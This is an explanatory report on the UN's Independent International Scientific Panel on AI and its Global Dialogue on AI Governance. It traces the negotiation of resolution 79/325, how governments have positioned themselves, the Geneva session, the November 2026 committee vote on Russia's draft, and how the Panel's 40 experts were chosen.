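# The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance

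## What the August 2025 resolution set up

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue). The Panel consists of 40 experts who review existing research on AI and report on it every year. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days at which governments discuss AI policy with companies, researchers and civil society groups. Neither body can make rules for anyone, and the resolution itself does not bind states.

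The Assembly paired the Panel with the Dialogue so that the Panel would gather evidence for discussion at the Dialogue. The Panel must present its annual report there, so delegates from a country with no AI research of its own hear the same findings as delegates from the United States or China. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which means the experts set out evidence that governments can use but don't tell them what to do.

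### Origin

Both ideas came from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group that UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up in 2023, according to IISD (2025), a research institute that follows UN negotiations. The group spent nearly a year mapping gaps in the international discussion of AI. It concluded that the discussion needed a factual basis grounded in science, according to Minkara (2026) of the UN's information centre in Washington. The UN concept note *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 118 countries were entirely absent from the prominent international initiatives on AI governance.

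Governments took up both recommendations in the Global Digital Compact, promising to establish the Panel and start the Dialogue. The Assembly adopted the Compact, an agreement on digital policy, in September 2024 as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. Governments still had to decide how many experts the Panel would have, who would pick them, and what a yearly meeting should produce. They also agreed to hold a high-level review of the Compact at the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. Much of the later argument was about what the Dialogue would contribute to that review.

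### The 2025 negotiation

In November 2024 the President of the General Assembly, Philémon Yang, asked Ambassadors Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor Gómez Hernández of Spain to lead the talks as "co-facilitators" (Spain's Foreign Ministry, *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel*, 2025). They consulted member states on 17 January and 19 February 2025 and other interested groups on 18 February. On 28 February they issued an outline, the *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (United Nations, 2025).

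That outline proposed a more ambitious Panel than the one that exists. Its experts would have watched for new developments, offered early warnings and started their own research on gaps in countries' capacity. The Panel's reports would also have informed the Dialogue, which would in turn have suggested subjects for the Panel to assess.

A first full text, the "zero draft", followed on 19 March. The timetable on the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page shows how slowly it moved. Delegates went through the zero draft five times between 1 April and 12 May and through its successor three times in the last third of May. The same timetable lists just two sessions for anyone other than governments, on 18 February and 2 April. That fits the complaint of Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger Over Inclusion*, that civil society, academia and industry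 got two invitations in eight months, for a couple of hours each. (Organisations could also send in written submissions, during three weeks in February.)

When Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) circulated revision 2 on 4 June, they described parts of it as "bridging proposals" and hoped to finish soon. But the Group of 77 and China, a negotiating bloc of 134 developing countries, said it could not support that draft, as the digital rights organisation Global Partners Digital reported in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025). Two more revisions followed. On 17 July Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) put revision 4 under a "silence procedure", which meant the text would count as agreed unless a delegation objected by one o'clock the next afternoon.

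At least one delegation presumably objected to revision 4, because a copy of the UN's document list in the blog post *AI Governance Cooperation* (2025) includes a fifth revision, dated 1 August, and the text that went to the Assembly differs from revision 4 in several places. The Assembly adopted that text on 26 August without a vote, which is weaker than unanimous support. In the automatic transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025), Argentina's delegate dissociates his country from the whole resolution, a formal way of letting a text pass without endorsing it. The US delegate dissociates his country from the passages on gender and on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030.

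### What changed between the drafts

The drafts differ most on who would choose the experts and what the Dialogue would produce. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) reproduced the zero draft's provisions one by one in its comments, and the civil society project CADE summarised revision 1 in *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025).

| Draft (2025) | Who chooses the Panel | What the Dialogue leads to |
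|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; the Assembly elects 40 advisers | A summary by the Co-Chairs |
| Revision 1, 15 May | A committee of 20 appoints 40 members | A declaration on AI governance, which the Assembly would adopt |
| Revision 2, 4 June | The Secretary-General proposes 40 names; the Assembly appoints them | A chapter on AI governance in the high-level review |
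| Revision 3, 24 June | As before, with at most two members per nationality | A separate Assembly resolution on AI governance, before the review |
| Revision 4, 17 July | As before, with at most two members per affiliation | A negotiated declaration, as input to the review |
| Final text, 26 August | As before, with at most two members per nationality or affiliation | Consultations to agree on "common understandings", as input to the review |

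The zero draft proposed a Panel of 60 people in two tiers, 20 experts and 40 advisers. The experts would have run the research areas, the working groups and all publications. The advisers, whom the General Assembly would have elected in equal shares from the UN's regional groups, would have contributed to that work. In revision 1, the co-facilitators merged the tiers into one body of 40 and added two institutions. One was an appointment committee, with ten members nominated by states and ten named by the Secretary-General. The other was a "Plenary on AI", a standing subsidiary of the Assembly that would meet twice a year, elect the ten committee members nominated by states, and comment on the Panel's work.

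Revision 2 replaced both with the method that remained in the final text. Global Partners Digital called this "a clear regression" towards control by states. That description may not fit, because states would have supplied half of the appointment committee, whereas now the Secretary-General draws up the list and the Assembly can act only on the names he puts forward. At the adoption meeting, Iran's delegate made the opposite complaint, that negotiators had largely disregarded developing countries' demands, including a plenary body and a central role for member states in nominations. Revision 4 did not mention nominations by member states, but states won back a phrase in the final text requiring the Secretary-General to give those nominations "due consideration".

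#### The military exclusion

The two bodies may not deal with military AI, and this limit became more explicit with each draft from June on. Revision 2 of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (4 June) applied the words "non-military domain" only to the commitments in the Global Digital Compact, so the limit covered the new bodies by implication. Revision 3 (24 June) applied the words to the resolution itself. Revision 4 (17 July) extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and this did not change afterward.

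The resolution leaves open what counts as military. Many AI systems are dual-use, serving both civilian and military ends, and Global Partners Digital warned in June that such systems might fall outside the mandate along with their consequences for human rights. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) raised the same question after adoption. The final wording refers to AI "for military purposes", which seems to limit the Panel by how AI is used, not by the type of technology. If so, the Panel could assess a commercial model's skill at finding software flaws, as long as it did not examine how armed forces use the model. A government that disliked such an assessment could still argue for a stricter reading, and Russia's delegate told the Assembly that the limit should apply "strictly".

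#### What goes to the review

Governments disagreed until the end about whether the Dialogue should produce an agreed text. Iran's delegate said the developing countries' demands included a negotiated outcome every two years. The US delegate objected even to the milder version that passed, saying that agreeing on areas of common understanding was unnecessary and did not fit well with an open and frank discussion.

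The shifts in the table's last column reflect that dispute. Revision 2 would have made the outcome a chapter in the review, with no separate text. Revision 3 would have made it a General Assembly resolution, the most formal option available, which CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes as a contentious point in the talks. CADE also considers the final rewrite of this provision (paragraph 8) the most significant change after revision 4. The rewrite replaced "negotiations" with "consultations" and removed both the word "declaration" and the idea that companies and civil society groups could endorse the result. It also moved responsibility from the diplomats in charge of the review to the two Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue.

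The Co-Chairs' task is still to get governments to "agree", the one strong verb kept from the earlier drafts. The paragraph does not specify what form the agreement should take or what happens if governments fail to reach one. Either a page of generalities or something close to the declaration envisaged in revision 4 would satisfy the text.

### The Panel and the Dialogue in the final text

Under resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (UN General Assembly, 2025), the Panel's 40 members serve three-year terms "in their personal capacity", so they represent neither their governments nor their employers. They must give the UN one summary report a year and may add thematic briefs, short assessments of a single subject, whenever they think one necessary. The resolution does not give governments a right to approve or amend these reports or briefs.

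The members' job is to synthesise and analyse existing research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI. The resolution dropped an earlier plan for them to do their own research, as the ICC had asked in its comments on the zero draft. It also dropped the word "capabilities", which both the elements paper and the zero draft had included alongside the other three. This omission probably matters little in practice, because nobody can assess the risks of AI without asking what it can do. The restriction to existing research matters more, because the Panel depends on research others have published, in a field where a finding can be out of date within months. The thematic briefs are its main means of keeping up between annual reports.

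The members elect two Co-Chairs from among themselves, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three Vice-Chairs. They can form working groups and consult outside experts informally. Up to twice a year, the Co-Chairs report on the Panel's work to the General Assembly and "hear views" there. These meetings are what remains of the Plenary on AI. Governments can comment on the Panel's work, but they have no standing committee through which to steer it. The elements paper would also have let the Dialogue suggest subjects to the Panel, but the final text omits this.

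The Dialogue has a broader remit. Its stated aims are to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and to close digital divides between and within countries, and its discussions cover seven themes:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in capacity, including developing countries' access to AI applications and high-performance computing
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
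- whether different countries' approaches to governing AI can work together
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open AI models

The co-facilitators added the seventh item only in revision 3, where they also expanded the second from two words ("capacity gaps") into the longest on the list. Both changes came after the Group of 77 and China, whose first priority was capacity-building, refused to back revision 2.

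For each session, the President of the General Assembly appoints two Co-Chairs, again one from a developed and one from a developing country. They pick the main topics and afterwards write a summary, which does not need any government's approval. Each session has a plenary meeting with a segment for senior government figures, the presentation of the Panel's report, and thematic discussions. The Dialogue takes place alongside other UN meetings, alternating between Geneva and New York. The Secretariat has to support both bodies "within existing resources".

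In September 2025, Chatham House judged that the new bodies looked "mostly powerless" and were also the most inclusive approach to governing AI anywhere. Both qualities result from how the resolution was drafted. Each time governments disagreed about giving the Dialogue a formal product, the co-facilitators chose softer wording, which is a large part of why nobody called for a vote.

### The launch in September 2025

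The Assembly had decided to start the Dialogue with an "informal meeting" during its annual gathering of leaders, and this took place in New York on 25 September 2025. Annalena Baerbock, by then President of the General Assembly, chaired it. In *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*, Baerbock (2025) said the Dialogue was meant to give every country, "large and small", a voice in shaping the technology. Guterres also spoke. So did Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, and Costa Rica's foreign minister, Arnoldo André Tinoco, whose countries had led the negotiation. The programme in the UN concept note also listed the prime minister of Bhutan, a minister of state from the United Arab Emirates and China's executive vice foreign minister among the opening speakers.

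The rest of the afternoon, just over two hours, was for short statements. Individual delegations had three minutes each before the microphone cut off, which left time for about 40 speakers, with non-governmental speakers interspersed among the states.

Guterres made the two substantive announcements. He opened the call for candidates for the Panel, which IISD reports ran until 31 October, and said he would soon begin consultations on a Global Fund for AI Capacity Development, to help poorer countries obtain computing power, data and training. *Secretary-General's remarks* (2025), the published text of his speech, describes policy, science and capacity as the three pillars of a global system for AI, with the Dialogue as the first and the Panel as the second. The third had no institution yet. He called the Panel "the world's early-warning system and evidence engine". "Evidence engine" fits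 the Panel's mandate well, but "early-warning system" is closer to the February elements paper than to the resolution. The experts could still use a thematic brief to warn of a danger if published research supported the warning.

### The calendar and the renewal clause

The Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026, and the first full session of the Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The second will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, back-to-back with a UN forum on science, technology and innovation, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2027*. The Co-Chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, have held the post since 16 October 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. They must look for the "common understandings", and if they wait until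 after the New York session, they will have about four months before the Assembly's 82nd session opens. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) recommended treating the first two sessions as one process because its ambitions for the Dialogue needed more than one year. The months between the sessions would go to deeper discussion and better-prepared proposals.

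The high-level review then takes up the future of both bodies. In drafts up to revision 2, the Assembly "shall" review the Panel and the Dialogue. Since revision 3, it "may" consider and decide on "the continuation of the terms of reference", which makes a review optional and ending the two bodies an explicit possibility. The resolution has no expiry date and no rule for what happens if the Assembly takes no decision. The natural reading is that both bodies would then continue, but a government that wanted to end them could argue that their terms need a positive decision to continue.

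The members' terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara. The General Assembly's 82nd session runs from September 2027 to September 2028, and Chatham House expects the assessment in 2028. The Assembly could therefore change the Panel's task or abolish the Panel at least five months before the first members' terms expire and after as few as two annual reports. If it does neither, it will still have to appoint new members by February 2029 for the Panel to continue.

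## What governments want from the UN on AI, and the first Dialogue in Geneva

Governments adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus without agreeing on what the UN should do about AI. The United States has since rejected both the Panel and the Dialogue. Developing countries see them as a way to take part in decisions that a few countries have so far made alone. The European Union and its partners care most about the Panel's independence, while Russia wants the General Assembly to affirm the UN's central role. Governments clashed over these aims in two recorded votes in 2026 and, more quietly, at the first Dialogue in Geneva.

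### The US objection

When the General Assembly considered the appointment of the Panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026, the US delegate, Lauren Lovelace, asked for a recorded vote. She called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). She said the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition this century.

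According to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026), Lovelace also said "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" if those bodies might come under the influence of authoritarian regimes that want "controlled surveillance societies". This worry has a basis in how the Assembly works. Every state has one vote, so the country that leads the world in AI counts as much as a country with no AI industry, and governments that use AI to watch their own citizens help write the texts.

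Eight days later, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi that "We totally reject global governance of AI", as AFP reported in *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He argued that AI adoption can't lead to a better future under "bureaucracies and centralised control". In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he also recalled that Vice President JD Vance had tried a year earlier to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity".

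The US alternative is cooperation among countries it chooses. The main example is Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it alongside the UN meetings. Pax Silica had 24 signatories after a summit in June 2026. Costa Rica, which co-led the negotiation of resolution 79/325, and El Salvador, which co-chaired the Geneva session, both joined that month, so at least some governments don't think they have to choose between the US initiative and the UN process. Washington isn't entirely closed to broader coordination either. A State Department official saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026).

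#### Is it overreach?

As a description of the two bodies, "overreach" is hard to defend. Neither of them can regulate anything. Nor is the subject foreign to the Assembly. Article 13 of the UN Charter gives it the task of initiating studies and making recommendations to promote economic, social and cultural cooperation, which is close to what the Panel and the Dialogue do. The United States itself led the Assembly's first resolution on AI, 78/265 of March 2024. (Readers sometimes confuse that text with 79/325.)

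The objection is stronger as a forecast. The Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue must look for "common understandings" on priorities, and diplomats tend to quote agreed language in later texts, which can put pressure on governments and companies to follow it. Guterres also called for a global governance system for AI at the opening of the Geneva session, as Tanner and colleagues report. Still, nothing in the resolution makes an understanding binding, and governments have to agree to it first, which the United States could refuse to do.

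#### The February vote

The Assembly appointed the Panel by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted no. Tunisia and Ukraine, which objected to one Russian expert, abstained. US allies in Europe and Asia voted yes, as did Russia and China, according to Newsday.

Those figures add up to 121, so 72 of the 193 member states cast no vote. Some were probably absent, some may have preferred not to take sides, and a state that owes the UN two years' dues can lose its vote. It would be wrong to count the 72 as opponents. Argentina, for example, had dissociated itself from the founding resolution but neither opposed the list nor abstained, so it either voted yes or did not vote. The 117 votes in favour are a solid majority of the membership (61%), but some way short of the consensus of August 2025.

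### Developing countries and China

The Group of 77 and China worry that AI governance will go on without them. At the adoption in August 2025, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the bloc, said the "full inclusion of developing countries" in shaping AI governance was key. He also warned others not to mistake the bloc's flexibility in the talks for a retreat from its priorities, above all capacity-building, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. In February, Uruguay's delegate, also speaking for the bloc, regretted that anyone had called a vote.

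The case for this position is that AI affects countries that had no part in making it or setting its rules. Tanner and colleagues cite the Panel's preliminary figures, which show that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, leaving roughly 10% for everyone else. A seat at a yearly meeting doesn't change that imbalance, so the bloc asks for both a say and practical help.

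China supports the bloc's demands, and its delegate urged the Panel in February to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". China has a large AI industry and models to export, so a programme that helps poorer countries adopt AI also serves its commercial interests, whereas most of the bloc's other members would receive the help.

### The European Union and its partners

In February the delegate of Cyprus spoke for the 27 EU members and 15 other countries, including Australia, Canada, South Korea and Ukraine. She called on the Panel's members to uphold their "scientific excellence and independence", and said the Panel's legitimacy depended on these. The UK delegate asked the members to agree on procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement, and then to publish them.

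The reasoning is that governments with opposed interests can only have a useful discussion if they start from facts that none of them controls. The EU also wants people from outside government to take part. Roberto Viola of the European Commission, speaking for the EU in Geneva, called their "presence and active involvement" as important as having all UN members there, according to *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Including them has a practical benefit, since companies and researchers know things about AI systems that ministries don't.

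This is compatible with what developing countries want, but the two groups mean different things by "capacity". Denmark's delegate, speaking for the EU in August 2025, said the new bodies would build capacity through "shared knowledge, common understanding and pooled experiences". Developing countries had also pressed for access to AI applications and high-performance computing, which cost far more than producing a report or holding a meeting.

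### Geneva, 6 and 7 July 2026

Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired the first full session. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* interprets the choice of two small countries as an effort to shift influence away from the Western nations that usually dominate such forums.

Preparation for the Dialogue took six months and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a release from ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. More than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July, but people who respond to a consultation are likely to favour more of it, so this is weak evidence of wider support. The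 split over priorities is more informative because it separates governments from most of the other groups they invited.

Accounts of the attendance differ widely:

| Source | Countries | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Co-Chairs, speaking just after the session | over 100 | 2,200 |
| CADE, on the Co-Chairs' Summary | 163 | more than 3,000 |
| EU diplomatic service | more than 170 | over 4,200 |

The middle row, from CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, is probably the most reliable, because the United Nations also reports 163 countries. CADE adds that over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations took part. The low figures come from Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The high figures, from EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), may include people who came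 for other events that week. All 193 member states could have taken part, but about 30 did not send a delegation, although Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 sat at the same table.

#### What the delegates argued about

There was no text to negotiate, so the disagreements were about emphasis. Guterres opened by calling for a global governance system, a pledge on AI and child safety, and a switch to renewable energy for all AI data centres by 2030. He also called for controls on autonomous weapons, which the UN's account called "killer robots". Military AI is outside the Dialogue's remit, an awkward limit because the same chips serve civilian and military systems.

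Five months after "totally" rejecting global governance, the United States sent a junior delegation to the Dialogue. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and respect for liberty. According to notes by the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026), she described AI as a new industry with large benefits if people adopt it widely. Sending her let the United States take part in the discussion without agreeing to be governed by it or conceding anything on the mandate.

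China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, said countries should uphold the UN as the "main channel" and focus on capacity-building. He defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products without "being coerced into taking sides", according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). He was presumably referring to US efforts to keep other countries away from Chinese technology. Jia also invited everyone to China's own AI conference later that month, where 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai. Chinese officials can present the organization as a supplement to the UN, but it also gives Beijing its own forum if the UN process stalls. Participants in a Brookings discussion on 23 July, quoted anonymously by Tanner and colleagues, noted that no Western and few African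 countries had signed, and thought the agreement was more about optics than clear commitments.

Viola asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a "race to the bottom", in which countries pursue technological advances regardless of the consequences.

#### The Co-Chairs' Summary

According to Zhang (2026), in *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*, a report by the Chinese state agency Xinhua, the Dialogue itself called for such a system. That overstates the outcome. The delegates adopted nothing, and the only product is a summary for which López and Tammsaar alone are responsible. They identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

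- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity, not access alone.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, and closing them takes sustained investment.
- Everyone involved must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
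- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers "a distinctive convening platform" for cooperation.

Few delegates, if any, would reject any of these. Capacity comes up throughout the first area and is the whole subject of the second, whereas safety, the top priority of most non-government groups, has no area of its own. That probably reflects who spoke most in the plenary, though the Co-Chairs may also have judged that governments disagreed most about safety. The wording on the UN is also modest. "A distinctive convening platform" is much weaker than China's "main channel", and mild enough that the United States could accept it.

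#### What critics made of it

The Brookings participants had mixed but fairly positive views of the Geneva Dialogue. Several were optimistic, and more than one called it the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and the way forward unclear. They also said that the Panel has a three-year term while the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more. That reads the mandate too strictly. According to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*, the Dialogue is annual, although the resolution schedules only the 2026 and 2027 sessions.

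Civil society groups were more critical of the format. Five coalitions published a joint assessment in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They praised the Co-Chairs but said that women and Indigenous Peoples had too little voice, that human rights came up unevenly across the themes, and that there were few chances to engage governments directly. Some of their requests suggest that the two-day meeting also had logistical problems. They want explicit confirmation for everyone on the speakers' list, two weeks' notice of changes to panels, and help with visas, especially for people from the Global South.

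The coalitions also wanted the Co-Chairs' Summary to name uses of AI that governments should ban or suspend. Their list includes biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design and AI that meaningfully enhances chemical, biological or nuclear threats. None of the four areas of convergence includes a ban. Two other items on the list, AI that enables lethal force and AI that picks targets without meaningful human control, would fall under the military exclusion, at least where armed forces use them. Governments had not shown convergence on the rest, so the Co-Chairs could hardly have reported it.

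### Russia's draft and the November vote

In November 2026 Russia brought a draft resolution on the two bodies to the Second Committee, the Assembly's economic and financial committee, on which all member states sit. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, presents the draft as supporting the Panel and the Dialogue.

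The draft is mild on its face. It would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI in development. Sputnik's *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (2026), from the Russian state agency's Chinese service, summarizes it as saying that AI should not become the privilege of a few states or companies and that developing countries should have wider access to it. Kommersant quotes a line requiring respect for human rights throughout the life of AI systems. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reports Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, as saying that the draft's supporters want to build their digital future without "a handful of states and corporations" dictating to them. The draft is close in substance to what the Group of 77 has asked for since 2025, and many governments with no sympathy for Russia would agree with it.

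The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release. Russian outlets give 42 abstentions. The UN's figure is the better one, and it also fits the rest of the meeting: with 47 abstentions 183 states took part, against 184 and 183 in two other votes the committee took, while the Russian figure would mean 178. (EconoTimes dates the vote to 25 November, but the first Russian reports appeared when it was still the evening of the 24th in New York.)

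| Decision | For | Against | Abstaining | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | consensus | – | – | – |
| Appointment of the Panel, February 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 | 72 |
| Russian draft in committee, November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 47 | 10 |

Most of the 57 were not voting against the Panel, and several governments that had backed it in February objected to how Russia was proceeding. Ireland's delegate, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had held substantive discussions there. EconoTimes does not name the process, but it is presumably the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. The UK delegate said the vote showed a lack of consensus. Canada's delegate, who also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, called their objections mainly procedural.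 Only the US complaint was about the draft's content, which its delegate said favoured particular technologies and approaches.

Chumakov dismissed these reasons as pretexts for delay. He has a point, because procedure is a convenient ground for opposing a text whose contents are popular, and a draft from Russia, Belarus and North Korea would have struggled to win Western votes whatever it said. But the procedural concern also has some basis. The Co-Chairs of the New York session must find common understandings for the review, and a resolution adopted by a divided vote six months earlier would give one side agreed language to start from.

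Two delegations outside the main camps pointed to weaknesses in the draft. Mexico voted yes but asked for respect for the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue, which suggests that some supporters feared the draft might interfere with them. Zambia abstained because developing and least developed countries had no secured resources to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue. Russia had less support among developing countries than its rhetoric implied. Even if every yes vote had come from the Group of 77, 55 of its 134 members would not have voted for the draft.

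The vote also partly supports Lovelace's warning in February. A Russian draft on the future of the two bodies won a majority over the objections of the United States and most of its allies. The draft is non-binding, though, and the committee can only recommend it to the full Assembly. Chumakov expects the Assembly to take it up in December, but no vote had been reported as of 5 December 2026. Since the same 193 states vote in the committee and the Assembly, the draft will probably pass unless Russia changes or withdraws it.

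### Preparing for New York

The new Co-Chairs have just over six months between their appointment and the New York session. They will have more evidence than their predecessors, who had only a preliminary report from the Panel in Geneva. According to CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Panel's first full annual report is expected in time for New York. But the Co-Chairs will work with a new Secretary-General, because Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. The Brookings participants cited this change as one reason for uncertainty. They doubted that the Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperate on specific issues, such as how to respond to incidents involving openly released models.

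López and Tammsaar said at the Global Network Initiative's meeting in Geneva that the work ahead was institutional follow-through, deeper regional inclusion and capacity-building. The civil society coalitions asked for online and regional consultations to continue and urged the new Co-Chairs to attend the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting that falls about halfway between the two Dialogues.

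Money is the most concrete open problem. The UN Secretariat has to run the Dialogue "within existing resources", which leaves little room for flying in delegates from poor countries. Meeting in New York helps a little, because nearly every government already has diplomats there who can attend. But those diplomats cover dozens of subjects, and a country that wants its AI regulator or a computer scientist to speak has to pay for the trip. Zambia's abstention in November suggests that some governments expect to attend in May without the people they would need to make use of the meeting.

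## How the 40 experts were chosen, and how independent they are

Delegates who come to New York without their own experts will have to rely on the Panel's 40 experts. How much they can trust the Panel depends on who its members are and who might influence them.

### From open call to appointment

Guterres opened the call for candidates at the September 2025 launch, and anyone outside the UN system could apply. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* asked for an online form and a CV of up to three pages, in English. The call covered expertise in AI, its uses in areas such as health and agriculture, and related subjects such as ethics and international law. The post is unpaid, so members keep their ordinary jobs, which raise many of the doubts about their independence.

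More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, and about one in 65 was chosen. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Guterres called this an "independent review" in his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The digital office is part of the Secretariat, which Guterres heads, though the review may have been independent of governments.

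The reviewers looked first for expertise, then for a mix of disciplines, regions, genders and levels of technological development. They also had to give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by governments. The FAQ doesn't explain how they weighed these criteria or state how many of the final 40 were government nominees.

The UN General Assembly's resolution 79/325 barred UN employees from the panel and allowed no more than two members per nationality or affiliation. Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so. Guterres submitted his 40 names in early February 2026. The Assembly appointed them on 12 February in a single vote on the whole list, so a government with doubts about one person had to take a position on all 40.

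### Who the members are

The members elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines as Co-Chairs at their first meeting, on 3 March 2026. Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and co-president of LawZero, a non-profit AI safety organisation. He won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Ressa is a journalist who co-founded the news site Rappler and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

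The Panel has 19 women and 21 men of 37 nationalities, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. About half come from developing countries. The regional spread is less even, as a count by the UN's five regional groups shows:

| Regional group | Panel members | Share of Panel | Share of UN member states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 20% | 28% |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 25% | 28% |
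| Eastern Europe | 3 | 8% | 12% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 10% | 17% |
| Western Europe and others (including the United States, Israel and Türkiye) | 15 | 38% | 15% |

The Western group's share of seats is two and a half times its share of member states. It would probably have been even larger if the reviewers had considered only where AI research happens.

Nationality also doesn't reliably show where members work. According to the biographies in the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*, four of the eight Africans hold professorships in Europe or North America. At least seven members have their main post in the United States, although only two are American. Two of the seven, Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal and Aleksandra Korolova of Latvia, teach at Princeton, which is the maximum the affiliation rule allows. Developing countries wanted experts with experience of AI under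 local conditions, which a nationality rule doesn't guarantee, although someone who grew up in Senegal or Iran can still know that country's needs well.

Most of the Panel's members are computer scientists. The exceptions include a philosopher (Mark Coeckelbergh), an expert on children's rights online (Sonia Livingstone), a former chief economist of Singapore's sovereign wealth fund (Leslie Teo), a physician and two physicists.

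### Whether governments should have a channel to the Panel

The main dispute over independence was about how much influence governments should have over the Panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the Group of 77 and China before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, describes it in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted a larger role in nominating experts and a "tenuous link" through which governments could give the Panel administrative and governance guidance. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel that might allow political influence.

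Governments are more likely to act on a report when they helped choose its questions and had a chance to correct it, and poor countries have few other ways to get their problems onto a global research agenda. But the governments with the largest AI industries, or the most to hide, would also have used that influence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which a council of member states would review the annual report and add footnotes, so that governments could record their objections without rewriting the experts' text. The final resolution includes nothing similar, and the Panel doesn't have to change anything in response to what governments tell its Co-Chairs in the Assembly.

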